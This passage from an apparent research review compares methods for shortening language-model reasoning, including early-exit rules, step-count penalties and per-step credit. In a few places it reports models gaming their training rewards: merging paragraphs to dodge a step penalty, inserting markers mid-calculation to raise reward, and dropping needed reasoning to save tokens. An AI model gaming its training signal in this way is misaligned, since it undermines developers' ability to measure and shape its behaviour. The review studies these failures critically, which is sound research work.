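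DEER's overall loss is small enough that it could be due to chance. Its loss on LiveCodeBench is probably real, although DEER's released code doesn't cover programming and Luo and Chen had to adapt it. Yang, Si and colleagues had also published Qwen3-32B results for four of the math tests, and their savings differ from Luo and Chen's by at most two percentage points, so a faulty rerun doesn't explain the low savings.

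Stopping early saves more tokens on easier problems. *When Is Thinking Enough?* reports that DEER cut Qwen3-32B's output by 43% on GSM8K and 36% on MATH-500, but by only 7% on GPQA Diamond. Across all five tests, DEER cut output by 23% and accuracy fell by 1.6 points, while DTSR cut output by 28.9% and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. DTSR also cut output by 32.0% on Qwen3-8B, where accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and by 34.9% on Qwen3-14B, where accuracy rose by 0.4 points.

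The limit of ten trials may also make DEER less effective on hard problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B wrote "Wait" about 3.2 times per 1,000 thinking tokens, so it would reach the tenth after roughly 3,100 tokens. In its correct responses, the answer first appeared after 7,624 tokens on average, so DEER must often have used up its trials before then.

Part of DEER's 10% saving on that test probably came from the fixed limit rather than the trials. About 13% of the responses used the full budget of 32,768 tokens. If no trial had ended them earlier, stopping them at 80% of that budget would save 5.6% of all thinking tokens on the test, more than half of DEER's saving.

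### Making another check less likely

Luo and Chen's own method, DoubtLess, has no stopping rule. A much smaller model reads the reasoning as the large model writes it, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The software compares the scores that the small model gives each possible next token under the two instructions, and adjusts the large model's scores accordingly:

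new score = large model's score + 5 × (score when brief − score when thorough).

Suppose the small model gives "But" a probability of 10% when told to be brief and 12% when told to be thorough. At the temperature Luo and Chen used, which sharpens differences between tokens, the adjustment cuts the weight of "But" to about a fifth of its original value. Predictions under the two instructions are similar while the model is still working toward an answer and diverge once it has one, so the method mostly discourages repeated checks.

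DoubtLess removed 31% of Qwen3-32B's thinking tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval for the change of −2.8 to +1.0. Luo and Chen call the accuracy unchanged, but the interval is consistent with a loss of up to 2.8 points. The method is also sensitive to the choice of small model. Replacing the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one, at the same strength, lowered the AIME 2025 score by 22 points.

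A much simpler baseline came close. A one-sentence prompt instruction telling Qwen3-32B to go straight to the answer and not recheck it removed 25% of the thinking tokens, more than either early-exit rule, and lowered the score by 1.0 point. The instruction worked less well on two other model families, where it removed 8% and 14% of the tokens, compared with 25% and 40% for DoubtLess.

### Early exit on newer models

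Nguyen and colleagues tested early exit on five models, most of them newer than those in the original papers. They recorded each model's full reasoning once, then replayed it to find where each rule would have stopped it. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of math, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | EntroCut | DTSR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
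| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 70.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 74.1% | 53.9% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 51.7% |

DTSR-1 asks for the score in the middle of the reasoning, unlike DTSR itself, so its poor results are weak evidence about DTSR. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each method's default settings, and a threshold chosen for the new model might have reduced the losses. But a developer who installs one of these methods as released would have the same problem. The loss of 8 to 12 points on the Qwen3.5 models is also far larger than any loss in the original reports.

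Trial answers are also harder to use for programming. A complete program averaged about 600 tokens in these tests, and the first 20 were mostly imports and function declarations. The model's confidence in those tokens can be very high even if it hasn't solved the problem. Generating a longer trial at every pause soon uses up the tokens saved by stopping early.

### What the checks cost

A trial answer to a math problem takes only a few tokens, but the model has to process the question and all the reasoning so far before it can write them. If the serving software caches the intermediate results of that processing, the trial answer adds almost no computation. Otherwise, the model has to process the same text again at every pause, and again each time the reasoning resumes.

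Dong and colleagues provide a formula for this cost. In the problem about ages, full reasoning took 1,065 tokens, including the answer. A rule that checked six times and stopped at 768 tokens would generate 796. If a service charged an outside developer a quarter as much for input tokens as for output tokens, with no discount for repeated text, the developer would pay the equivalent of about 1,630 output tokens, even without counting the question. Stopping early would then cost roughly 50% more than letting the model finish.

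Shorter output does not always take less time. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, DEER shortened the output on MATH-500 but raised the average time per problem from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds, while DTSR lowered it to 1.9. The DEER software held each problem in a batch until all were ready for their trials, so a better implementation could probably avoid most of the delay.

Some of the reasoning cut by stopping early can also reappear in the answer, as it does after a forced close. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model wrote a second closing tag after DEER had inserted the first. The average over five tests was 33.9% for QwQ-32B, 16.3% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.3% for Qwen3-14B. A second tag never appeared in the DeepSeek model's math responses when the model had closed its own reasoning, and was most common when DEER had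 removed most of the reasoning.

Koh and colleagues then increased the DeepSeek model's attention to the inserted tag, which stopped most of the extra reasoning. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had kept reasoning after the tag, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. That reasoning had evidently been useful, so DEER had stopped the model too soon in at least some of these cases. Accuracy on the other 401 problems rose by about 3 points, so overall accuracy was almost unchanged.

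### Comparison with a fixed budget

Most early-exit studies compare their method with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues compared theirs with a forced close at the same token count on every question. They used half of the questions to choose settings for each approach that would lose no more than 5% of all questions, then measured the savings on the other half. A question counted as lost if the model answered it correctly with full reasoning but not with shortened reasoning.

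Dong and colleagues tested 15 combinations of model and task. A policy that could choose among four signals (confidence, entropy, a jump in confidence and answer agreement) saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of them. Answer agreement alone saved less in 14. The trial answers added only 0.8–7.2% to the reasoning tokens, too little to explain the shortfall. They point instead to confident wrong answers. To keep the losses under 5%, the threshold has to be so strict that the rule seldom stops the model early.

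Combining signals helped on some tasks. Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on eight features, including confidence, agreement, the number of tokens so far and the frequency of words such as "wait". With the Qwen3 models, its token savings on GSM8K and MATH-500 were 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points higher than the fixed budget's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, its savings were 4.4 to 14.3 points lower with all four models. Averaged over all 15 combinations, the classifier saved 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed budget 20.5%.

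The settings also don't transfer well. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a policy on one task and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of 44 task pairs. Recalibrating on the new task solved the problem every time, but it requires questions with known answers.

### Keeping a cap behind the rule

A token limit covers the cases in which an early-exit rule never triggers, such as when the answer never settles. DEER also cannot pause to check the answer if the model stops writing "Wait", and it stops checking after ten failed trials. The questions on which a rule never triggers are likely to be the hardest and longest.

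Luo and Chen's tests with a coding agent show how much the fallback can matter. The agent wrote a program, ran the tests and had one chance to fix a failure, with up to 4,096 thinking tokens per turn. Normally, 16–20% of its turns used all of those tokens and produced no program. DEER eliminated these turns because it closed the thinking section after at most 80% of the budget. It also cut thinking tokens by 41% and raised the share of problems solved from 88.4% to 92.9%. ThinkBrake, which has no such limit, lowered that share by 6.9 points.

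Guaranteeing a maximum length still requires a hard cap on total output as well as the thinking limit. Both limits can be looser than they would be without early exit, because the exit rule already stops the reasoning on many easy questions and the limits are mainly needed for the rest.

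## Is it better to count reasoning steps than tokens?

A model trained to use fewer steps is less likely to drop its reasoning than one trained to use fewer tokens, but it can put the same reasoning into fewer, longer steps. Step penalties have beaten several token penalties in experiments, but some of those token penalties were also much harsher. Milder token penalties, and a crude one used with a better training algorithm, have come close or done as well.

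### What a token penalty misses

Instead of charging a fixed rate per token, some length penalties compare each response with the correct responses to the same question. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, include a penalty of this kind in their reward. On its own, it would be

reward = C × (1 − α × σ(z)),

z = (tokens used − average for correct responses) ÷ standard deviation for correct responses,

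where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any z into a number between 0 and 1, so no response can lose more than α.

Suppose a model solves the hall problem twice, once in 200 tokens and once in 400 because it adds the check. The average is 300 and the standard deviation 100, so z is −1 for the short response and +1 for the long one. With α at 0.2, the short response earns a reward of 0.95 and the long one 0.85. The long response would still earn 0.85 if it had made the $3,420 error in step 4 and the check had corrected it. The formula's only inputs are the response's length and the answer's correctness, so the reward is the same whether or not the check was necessary.

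Rewarding correctness gives a model some reason to keep useful checks, since it will get more answers wrong without them. The strength of this incentive depends on how often checks help. At the lengths in this example, always checking earns an average reward of 0.85, while never checking earns 0.95 multiplied by the share of answers that are right without a check. If checking corrects fewer than about one answer in ten, training favors dropping it altogether. A penalty on steps involves the same trade-off, although the penalty for each check may be different.

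*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes research that found that ordinary length penalties discourage necessary tokens in long correct responses and encourage redundant tokens in short responses.

A model can also lower its token count by leaving out reasoning. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, demonstrated this with ShorterBetter, an earlier method that uses the length of the shortest correct response in each group as the target. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this method and tested it on MATH-500 during training. Accuracy was stable at around 200 updates, then declined as the responses kept shrinking. The model could still shorten its responses after 600 updates, and its thinking section eventually became empty. It could still have reasoned in its answers, but since accuracy also fell, it had probably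 lost reasoning it needed.

### Step Pruner

Wu and colleagues' alternative, Step Pruner, penalizes paragraphs instead of tokens. It treats every blank line as the end of a step. For each question, the model writes four responses, and the correct response with the fewest steps sets the target:

reward = C − β × (steps used − target).

For a wrong response, C is 0 and the second term applies only if the response exceeds the target, so a wrong response gains nothing from being short. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.01. In this invented group, the target is 20 steps.

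| Response | Paragraphs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 50 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | 10 | 0.00 |
| Wrong | 60 | −0.40 |

A correct response scores below a short wrong one only if it has more than 100 extra paragraphs. When all four responses are wrong, training skips the question, because there is no correct response to set a target. Without this rule, accuracy on MATH-500 was 78.4% instead of 92.0%.

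Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 40,000 math problems, once with a step penalty and once with ordinary GRPO, which has none. The table gives the accuracy and average token count for each version.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary GRPO | Step Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3%, 14,839 | 53.3%, 9,222 | 50.0%, 4,502 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52.0%, 8,195 | 50.0%, 6,456 | 51.5%, 3,925 |
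| MATH-500 | 91.8%, 4,053 | 93.0%, 3,009 | 92.0%, 1,353 |
| GSM8K | 85.6%, 508 | 88.8%, 919 | 89.0%, 344 |

On AIME 2024, Step Pruner used 69.7% fewer tokens than the original model and solved one fewer problem out of 30. But ordinary GRPO achieved more than half of that reduction without counting steps. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues cut off training responses at 8,000 tokens, which already pushed the model toward shorter reasoning. The step penalty then roughly halved the remaining token count.

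The savings extended to coding, where output on LiveCodeBench fell by 46% and accuracy fell from 34.7% to 34.3%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost more accuracy, dropping from 87.8% to 84.8% on MATH-500 while using less than half as many tokens.

### Merging steps

Early in training with Step Pruner, the model wrote fewer, slightly longer paragraphs, and its responses became shorter. Later it began to merge several steps into one paragraph. The paragraphs grew much longer and the responses stopped shrinking.

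In the hall problem, the five steps and the check might take six paragraphs. If the model removed the blank lines, the paragraph count would fall from six to one, but the response would still be 400 tokens long and contain the unnecessary check.

Wu and colleagues therefore stop training once responses no longer get shorter. A stronger penalty made the problem worse. With β at 0.1, the model merged steps early on instead of gradually removing redundant ones, and its final responses were longer than with β at 0.01 or below. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed high at every setting.

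That last result points to the main advantage of counting paragraphs. A model that merges paragraphs fails to save tokens but keeps its reasoning, whereas one that drops reasoning to save tokens can lose accuracy. But developers have to stop training in time with either method, and they could stop ShorterBetter before accuracy fell much. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, ShorterBetter scored 90.4% on MATH-500 with 1,086 tokens, not far from Step Pruner's 92.0% with 1,353. The gap was larger on GSM8K, where ShorterBetter scored 81.6% and Step Pruner 89.0%.

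### The unit or the strength of the penalty

Wu and colleagues also compared a penalty per paragraph directly with a penalty per token. The table again gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Test | 0.01 per paragraph | 0.001 per token |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 4,502 | 40.0%, 3,165 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5%, 3,925 | 48.0%, 3,021 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0%, 1,353 | 64.2%, 598 |
| GSM8K | 89.0%, 344 | 66.6%, 92 |

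Wu and colleagues conclude that penalizing length directly can harm a model. Their comparison shows that a harsh penalty does harm, but not that counting tokens caused it, because their token penalty was also far stronger than their paragraph penalty. At 0.001 per token, a 60-token paragraph is penalized by 0.06, six times as much as under the paragraph penalty, and 1,000 extra tokens cancel the whole reward for a correct answer. L1, which trained successfully, used a per-token penalty less than a third as large.

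The same doubt applies to their tests of other units, which were sentences, stretches of text between words such as "wait" and "however", and paragraphs merged when their content was similar. Smaller units led to shorter responses but generally lower accuracy. A response contains more sentences than paragraphs, so if the penalty per unit stayed the same, smaller units also made the total penalty larger.

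At least one token penalty in the study, TrainEfficient, did little harm to accuracy. It matched the original model on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K and came within 0.2 points of it on MATH-500, but it saved fewer tokens than Step Pruner on three of the four tests.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty. They used the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same training problems as Wu and colleagues, with the bluntest token penalty there is: any response over a limit, such as 4,000 tokens, earns nothing. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 declined throughout training. They traced the decline to three faults in the algorithm and changed each one:

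- GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the advantages unreliable when the limit cuts off many responses. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch raised accuracy by about three percentage points at the same length.
- GRPO ignores a token in an update if its probability has already changed too much. This affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of them were words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "thus", which open new lines of reasoning. Liu and colleagues allowed larger increases in probability.
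- At the start of training, nearly half the questions taught the model nothing, because all 16 responses earned zero. Later, up to about 40% were so easy that all 16 responses earned the full reward. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds and drew new questions.

With all three changes, responses became more than 70% shorter and the model regained its original accuracy. Under the same recipe, more elaborate length penalties gave developers finer control over the trade-off between length and accuracy but did not improve the trade-off itself.

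This is a strong counterexample to the claim that token penalties inevitably damage reasoning, but it may not hold for newer models that make better use of large budgets. After Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary GRPO under a tight limit, it lost 22 points at a generous one. We don't know whether the three changes would prevent that loss. Step Pruner also used ordinary GRPO, so it might do better with an improved algorithm.

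### Counting words such as "Wait"

Steps can also be counted by marker words. Unlike blank lines, these words usually appear where a model expresses uncertainty, rechecks something or changes approach, so penalizing them mostly leaves straightforward calculation unpenalized.

Yu and colleagues penalize tokens as well as reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". They keep the token penalty because a model can be wordy without using any of the listed words. On five sets of math problems, the combination shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53.1% and raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. A token-only method in the same comparison shortened responses by 58.1% and raised accuracy by 1.4 points. This is some evidence that counting reflection words adds useful information, though the two methods may also differ in how well their settings suited the model.

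Yu and colleagues also found that wrong responses contain more reflection words than correct ones, and concluded that excessive reflection leads models into error. But models use more of these words on harder problems, which they also get wrong more often, so the correlation would appear even if reflection did no harm.

*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower use of such a penalty. The software company JetBrains released the report's coding model in 2026, in thinking and non-thinking versions. In an early training run, the non-thinking version began to reason aloud in its answers, repeatedly writing "Wait". A penalty modeled on Yu and colleagues' cut these words from an average of 7.3 to 0.6 per math response. Their rate per 1,000 characters also fell, from 0.75 to 0.21, so shorter responses explain only part of the drop. To control length itself,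 the team used a separate token penalty that starts only when a response approaches the maximum length.

### Step-GRPO

*Step-GRPO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses marker words in both the sampling and the reward. During training, the software prompts the model for a trial answer at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as DEER does. If the model's confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95, the response ends there with that answer. The finished model needs no trial answers, because it should have learned to stop by itself.

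The number of steps, k, is one more than the number of marker words. The reward compares k with μ, the average number of steps in the correct responses to the same question:

reward = 0.1 × C × [1 − 0.5 × tanh((k − μ) ÷ μ)] + 0.9 × F,

where F is 1 if the response has the required format. The function tanh keeps the adjustment within bounds, since its value always lies between −1 and 1.

For a correct response with 3 steps when the average is 6, (3 − 6) ÷ 6 = −0.5 and tanh(−0.5) is about −0.46, so the factor in square brackets is 1 + 0.5 × 0.46, or 1.23. The table shows this response in an invented group of five responses, all in the required format.

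| Response | Steps | Factor | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.23 | 1.023 | +1.23 |
| Correct | 6 | 1.00 | 1.000 | +0.78 |
| Correct | 9 | 0.77 | 0.977 | +0.33 |
| Wrong | 2 | – | 0.900 | −1.17 |
| Wrong | 15 | – | 0.900 | −1.17 |

The format makes up most of the reward, but it doesn't affect the advantages here because all five responses use it. The factor never falls below 0.5, so a correct response always earns more reward than a wrong one in the same format. The average excludes wrong responses. When Chen, Wang and colleagues included them, average accuracy on three tests fell from 76.5% to 72.6%, perhaps because some wrong responses were very short and made sound reasoning look long by comparison.

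### Testing Step-GRPO's claims

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared Step-GRPO with several token penalties on six tests: GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives average accuracy, followed in parentheses by token use as a percentage of the original model's.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% (100%) | 79.3% (100%) | 61.2% (100%) |
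| GRPO without a length penalty | 80.9% (89.7%) | 79.3% (86.9%) | 66.1% (88.3%) |
| Standard length penalty | 78.4% (53.2%) | 77.6% (52.8%) | 60.7% (57.5%) |
| Soft overlong penalty | 80.4% (67.9%) | 77.4% (69.2%) | 61.5% (76.1%) |
| GRPO-λ | 79.9% (62.9%) | 77.5% (61.5%) | 61.9% (68.3%) |
| Step-GRPO | 82.1% (68.0%) | 79.1% (68.7%) | 63.2% (69.7%) |

The standard penalty comes from Kimi 1.5, an earlier reasoning model. The soft overlong penalty is the kind Mellum 2 uses near its maximum length. GRPO-λ adjusts its penalty based on how many responses in the group are correct.

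Chen, Wang and colleagues emphasize that Step-GRPO outscored the standard penalty on Qwen3-8B, 82.1% to 78.4%. But the standard penalty saved more tokens, 46.8% compared with 32.0%, which may explain its lower score. They also write that the standard penalty's accuracy on AIME 2025 "drops to 60.0%", and infer that it forced the model to cut essential reasoning. But the original model also scored 60.0% on that test. The penalty did lose the two-problem improvement, out of 30 problems, that ordinary GRPO had brought.

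Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence for a collapse. With the standard penalty, accuracy on validation problems fell from about 82% to 74% as the responses got shorter. With Step-GRPO, accuracy stayed near 82% while the average response length fell from about 9,000 to 4,000 tokens.

On Qwen3-8B, the soft overlong penalty is the fairest comparison for Step-GRPO because it saved almost exactly as many tokens. Step-GRPO averaged 1.7 points higher, but the whole lead came from the two AIME tests, where it solved 45 of 60 problems and the soft penalty solved 40. With one attempt at each problem, a difference of five could easily be luck. On the other four tests, the soft penalty averaged 87.2% and Step-GRPO 85.7%.

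Most of that difference came from GPQA Diamond, the science test. Step-GRPO scored 56.1%, down from the original model's 62.1%, a loss of 12 correct answers out of 198. Counting steps probably wasn't the cause, since GRPO without any length penalty did slightly worse, at 54.6%. All the training problems were mathematical, but the model trained on the same problems with the soft penalty scored 62.6%, so the decline was avoidable.

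Results on the two smaller models were mixed. Step-GRPO beat all three token penalties on both, by 1.3 to 2.5 points, which is stronger evidence than a lead on one model. But it was no more accurate than the original model on Qwen3-4B, and on Qwen3-1.7B it scored 2.9 points below GRPO without a length penalty.

It's also unclear how much of any lead comes from the step count, because Step-GRPO cuts off confident responses during training as well. On three of the tests, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with the cuts but without the step reward averaged 7,941 tokens, compared with 7,908 for ordinary GRPO, so the cuts alone didn't shorten responses. Adding the step reward lowered the average to 6,901. The effect of the cuts on accuracy is harder to judge, because two of the three average lengths listed for the version without cuts are identical to those of the soft overlong penalty, which suggests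 a mix-up in the table.

### Budgets stated in steps

Developers can also set the requested budget in steps. Since models can't keep track of their tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether a coarser unit would work better. They split their 1,000 training examples into steps at blank lines and inserted a countdown, such as "3 steps left", before each step. Counting down worked better than counting up in early trials, perhaps because the last step always has the same number. They then requested different numbers of steps on AIME 2024.

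| Steps requested | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps used | 123 | 90 | 80 | 82 | 136 |
| Thinking tokens | 7,252 | 6,277 | 5,396 | 5,552 | 7,551 |
| Steps used, with a forced stop | 16 | 32 | 59 | 78 | 136 |
| Tokens per step, with a forced stop | 96 | 94 | 80 | 70 | 56 |
| Thinking tokens, with a forced stop | 1,517 | 2,963 | 4,636 | 5,409 | 7,551 |

Without enforcement, asking a model for a set number of steps had almost no effect. A model asked for 16 steps used 123, and sometimes it kept counting down into negative numbers. It used about as many tokens as when asked for 256 steps.

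When the software ended the thinking section once the count of remaining steps reached zero, the model wrote longer steps. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as a hack around the limit, but the longer steps only partly made up for there being fewer of them. From the largest budget to the smallest, the number of steps fell by a factor of 8.5 while the length of each step rose by a factor of 1.7, so total thinking fell by a factor of five. Some of the lost reasoning probably moved into the answer, which grew from 754 tokens to 1,111.

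Forcing the model to stop at the end of a step also did not work better than forcing it to stop at a token limit. The model solved 23.3% of the problems with 32 steps, which took 2,963 tokens. A similar model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained to follow token budgets solved 30.0% when it was forced to stop reasoning at 2,048 tokens. The difference of two problems out of 30 is weak evidence about which stop is better, but it doesn't support stopping by steps. The countdown also added many tokens, about six per step.

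*Think in Blocks* (Zhu, Chen and Mao, 2025) uses much larger units and lets the model set its own budget. The paper's version of Qwen3-8B first outputs the number of reasoning blocks it will write, then writes them with a marker between blocks. It can also output zero and answer directly. The model learned the format by imitating 7,000 examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally trained with GRPO.

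The final reward penalizes the number of blocks, their average length and any mismatch between the announced and actual number. The penalty on block length should discourage the merging that Wu and colleagues saw, but it also brings back the kind of measure that counting steps was supposed to replace. Easy problems mostly got no blocks and harder ones got more. On 1,000 math problems, the length of correct responses fell by 25.1%, from 7,735 to 5,791 tokens, and accuracy went from 85.5% to 85.3%.

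A user can also limit the number of blocks. The software then keeps the model from outputting a budget above that limit, and the model writes its response as it would if it had produced the same budget without a limit.

| Limit on blocks | Accuracy | Average tokens in correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 5,791 |
| At most 6 | 80.4% | 5,466 |
| At most 2 | 77.9% | 4,860 |
| None allowed | 59.0% | 1,046 |
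| At least 7 | 80.2% | 7,618 |

Limiting the model to two blocks reduced token use by only 16.1% and lowered accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, even though the model usually wrote three to five blocks without a limit. Either the remaining blocks got longer or the model wrote more blocks than it had announced, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge can happen.

Accuracy fell by 4.9 points with a limit of six blocks, which is odd because most problems already used fewer than six. Perhaps changing the number of blocks the model first chose disturbs it even when the new number is reasonable. The block limit is a poor way to save tokens in this model, even though training with blocks worked reasonably well.

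*Thinking Economically* (2026) combines a step budget with control over the length of each step. Its method, HAB, estimates how much reasoning a question needs, then instructs the model to stay within a corresponding range of steps. Steps differ in how many tokens they need, and a step budget doesn't control how many each one uses, so HAB also trains the model to be economical within each step.

### Meaning or layout

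We can test what a count measures by changing how the reasoning looks without changing the argument. The table applies this test to the hall problem, counting the check as one paragraph.

| Response | Tokens | Steps by paragraph | Steps by marker word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, then a check that begins with "Wait" | 400 | 6 | 2 |
| The same text in a single paragraph | 400 | 1 | 2 |
| The original layout, with "Wait" removed | 399 | 6 | 1 |
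| Five steps and no check | 200 | 5 | 1 |

Counts of paragraphs and marker words both depend on how the reasoning is presented. If we count paragraphs, the second response looks far more efficient than the last one, although it is twice as long and repeats everything. If we count marker words, removing "Wait" hides the unnecessary check.

The number of paragraphs can still be a useful guide to the number of reasoning steps if models format their responses consistently. Wu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 to count the reasoning steps in 2,000 responses and found a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs. But their prompt told Gemini that blank lines separate paragraphs and that even short paragraphs should count, which steered it toward the result they were testing for. Even so, the number of paragraphs accounts for less than half of the variation in the number of steps. The responses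 also came from the model before training, and the correlation should weaken once a penalty on paragraphs has taught the model to merge them.

Marker words are a better guide to rechecking, but only in models that use them when they recheck. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit subjects where reasoning lacks such markers.

If step penalties remove repetition but spare useful checks, checks should make up a larger share of the remaining reasoning. Wu and colleagues used Gemini to label the sentences in their models' responses. Checking and self-correction made up 21.0% of sentences with Step Pruner and 12.8% with ShorterBetter, a clear difference, though the two models' responses also differed in length. In a similar comparison using GPT-4o, Chen, Wang and colleagues found that checks made up 22.9% of steps with Step-GRPO and 21.7% with GRPO-λ. That gap is too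 small to support their conclusion that Step-GRPO removes wordiness while preserving essential checks. Neither comparison shows whether the remaining checks were useful.

Blocks come closest to measuring content. Zhu and colleagues prepared their training examples by asking a model to divide each solution where its approach changed, for instance from calculation to checking. But they also told it to fit as much as possible into each block and set the minimum and maximum number of breaks according to the problem's difficulty rating, so the number of blocks partly reflects that rating. When the trained model writes its own markers, they may not fall between steps.

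*Break the Block* (2026) shows that markers can stop matching reasoning steps when training rewards them. It studies a diffusion language model, which fills in text block by block instead of strictly one token at a time. When the researchers kept the number of markers under control, each block matched a step, such as working out an increased value or deriving the profit from it. Without that control, the model increased its reward by inserting markers in the middle of a single calculation. Step Pruner's model did the opposite, merging separate steps because each one lowered its reward. In both cases the number of steps changed without any corresponding change in the argument.

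Weighting steps differently still requires deciding where each one begins and ends. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* weights each step by its contribution to the answer, but it defines steps as chunks of roughly equal token length, extended to the next line break. A chunk can therefore contain the end of a necessary calculation and the start of a redundant check.

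## Can a method tell which steps of the reasoning are needed?

A method can partly tell which steps are needed. In the best test so far, a model trained on step scores lost accuracy when the researchers attached the same scores to the wrong steps. The scores are least reliable for steps that check earlier work, which help only when there is an error to find.

Step Pruner and Step-GRPO count steps and treat them all alike. The methods below estimate the value of each step or token. Most do this during training, when the correct answer is available, by measuring how much a step raises the probability that the model assigns to that answer. Training then favors brevity most strongly where the gain is small. The finished model doesn't need to calculate these scores, because it should have learned to write fewer low-value steps.

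### Credit for raising the model's confidence

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from March 2026, introduces a method called SWAP. Once the model has written a response, the software returns to the end of each step and reads off the probability, p, that the model would give the correct answer at that point. A step earns credit only if it raises p above every earlier level:

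credit = max(0, ln(p after the step) − highest earlier ln(p)).

For answers longer than one token, SWAP averages the log probabilities of the tokens.

A response longer than the median correct response to the same question also incurs a penalty:

total penalty = (length − median length) ÷ median length.

SWAP divides this penalty among the steps in proportion to e^(−gain ÷ τ), where the gain is the change in ln(p) since the previous step and τ controls how unequal the shares are.

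Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 from the question alone, then 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 after each of four steps. The response has 1,400 tokens and the median is 1,000, so the total penalty is 0.4. With τ at 1, the steps get the following scores.

| Step | Probability afterward | Credit | Share of penalty | Credit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 13% | +0.86 |
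| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 42% | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 27% | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 18% | +0.51 |

Step 3 gets no credit because it only recovers probability lost earlier. Without this rule, a model could get credit repeatedly by lowering its confidence and then restoring it. But the rule also denies credit to a step that corrects a real mistake, unless the correction raises the probability to a new high.

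In correct responses, each token then receives the standardized scores of its own step and all later ones. Step 2 therefore shares the credit for step 4's gain. That is fair if step 4 used step 2, but SWAP tracks only the order of the steps, so step 2 gets the credit either way.

Its steps are also large, at about 350 tokens each. In the hall problem, a single step would cover the whole solution and three-quarters of the check. But reducing the steps to 150 tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 83.6%. Increasing them to 650 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 33.9% to 29.0% and made the responses longer.

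The researchers trained two DeepSeek models on 40,000 math problems and tested them on five sets of competition problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, and its average length fell from 8,283 tokens to 4,072. The strongest baseline, Laser-D, which adapts a penalty on total length to the difficulty of the question, reached 66.7% with 4,573 tokens, so SWAP's advantage over it was mainly in length. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more. The researchers also trained versions of this smaller model without parts of the method.

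| Version of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole response, no step scores | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step credit, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step credit, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Placing the penalty on low-gain steps saved another 25% of the tokens compared with spreading it evenly, and accuracy was the same. The even penalty evidently didn't remove essential reasoning here. The step credit seems to have helped accuracy more, since the version with credit and no penalty already scored 4.8 points above the original.

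### Removing a step to see what changes

The step-level *SmartThinker*, first posted in July 2025, shares only its name with the 2026 method mentioned earlier. It splits the reasoning at blank lines and asks how much the correct answer's probability would fall if one step were missing:

contribution = 1 − (probability without the step ÷ probability with it)².

A step's contribution is zero if removing it doesn't lower the probability. The researchers divide the contribution by the number of tokens in the step and call the result reasoning density. If removing a 40-token step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, its contribution is 0.56 and its density is 0.014 per token. An 80-token step with the same effect has half the density, so training pushes harder to shorten it.

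Repetition can make this measure underrate a step. In the hall problem, both step 5 and the check state that the profit is $2,040. Removing either one leaves the other, so both could score close to zero even though the model needs one of them. Removing step 1 may also have little effect, because step 2 already contains the number that follows from it.

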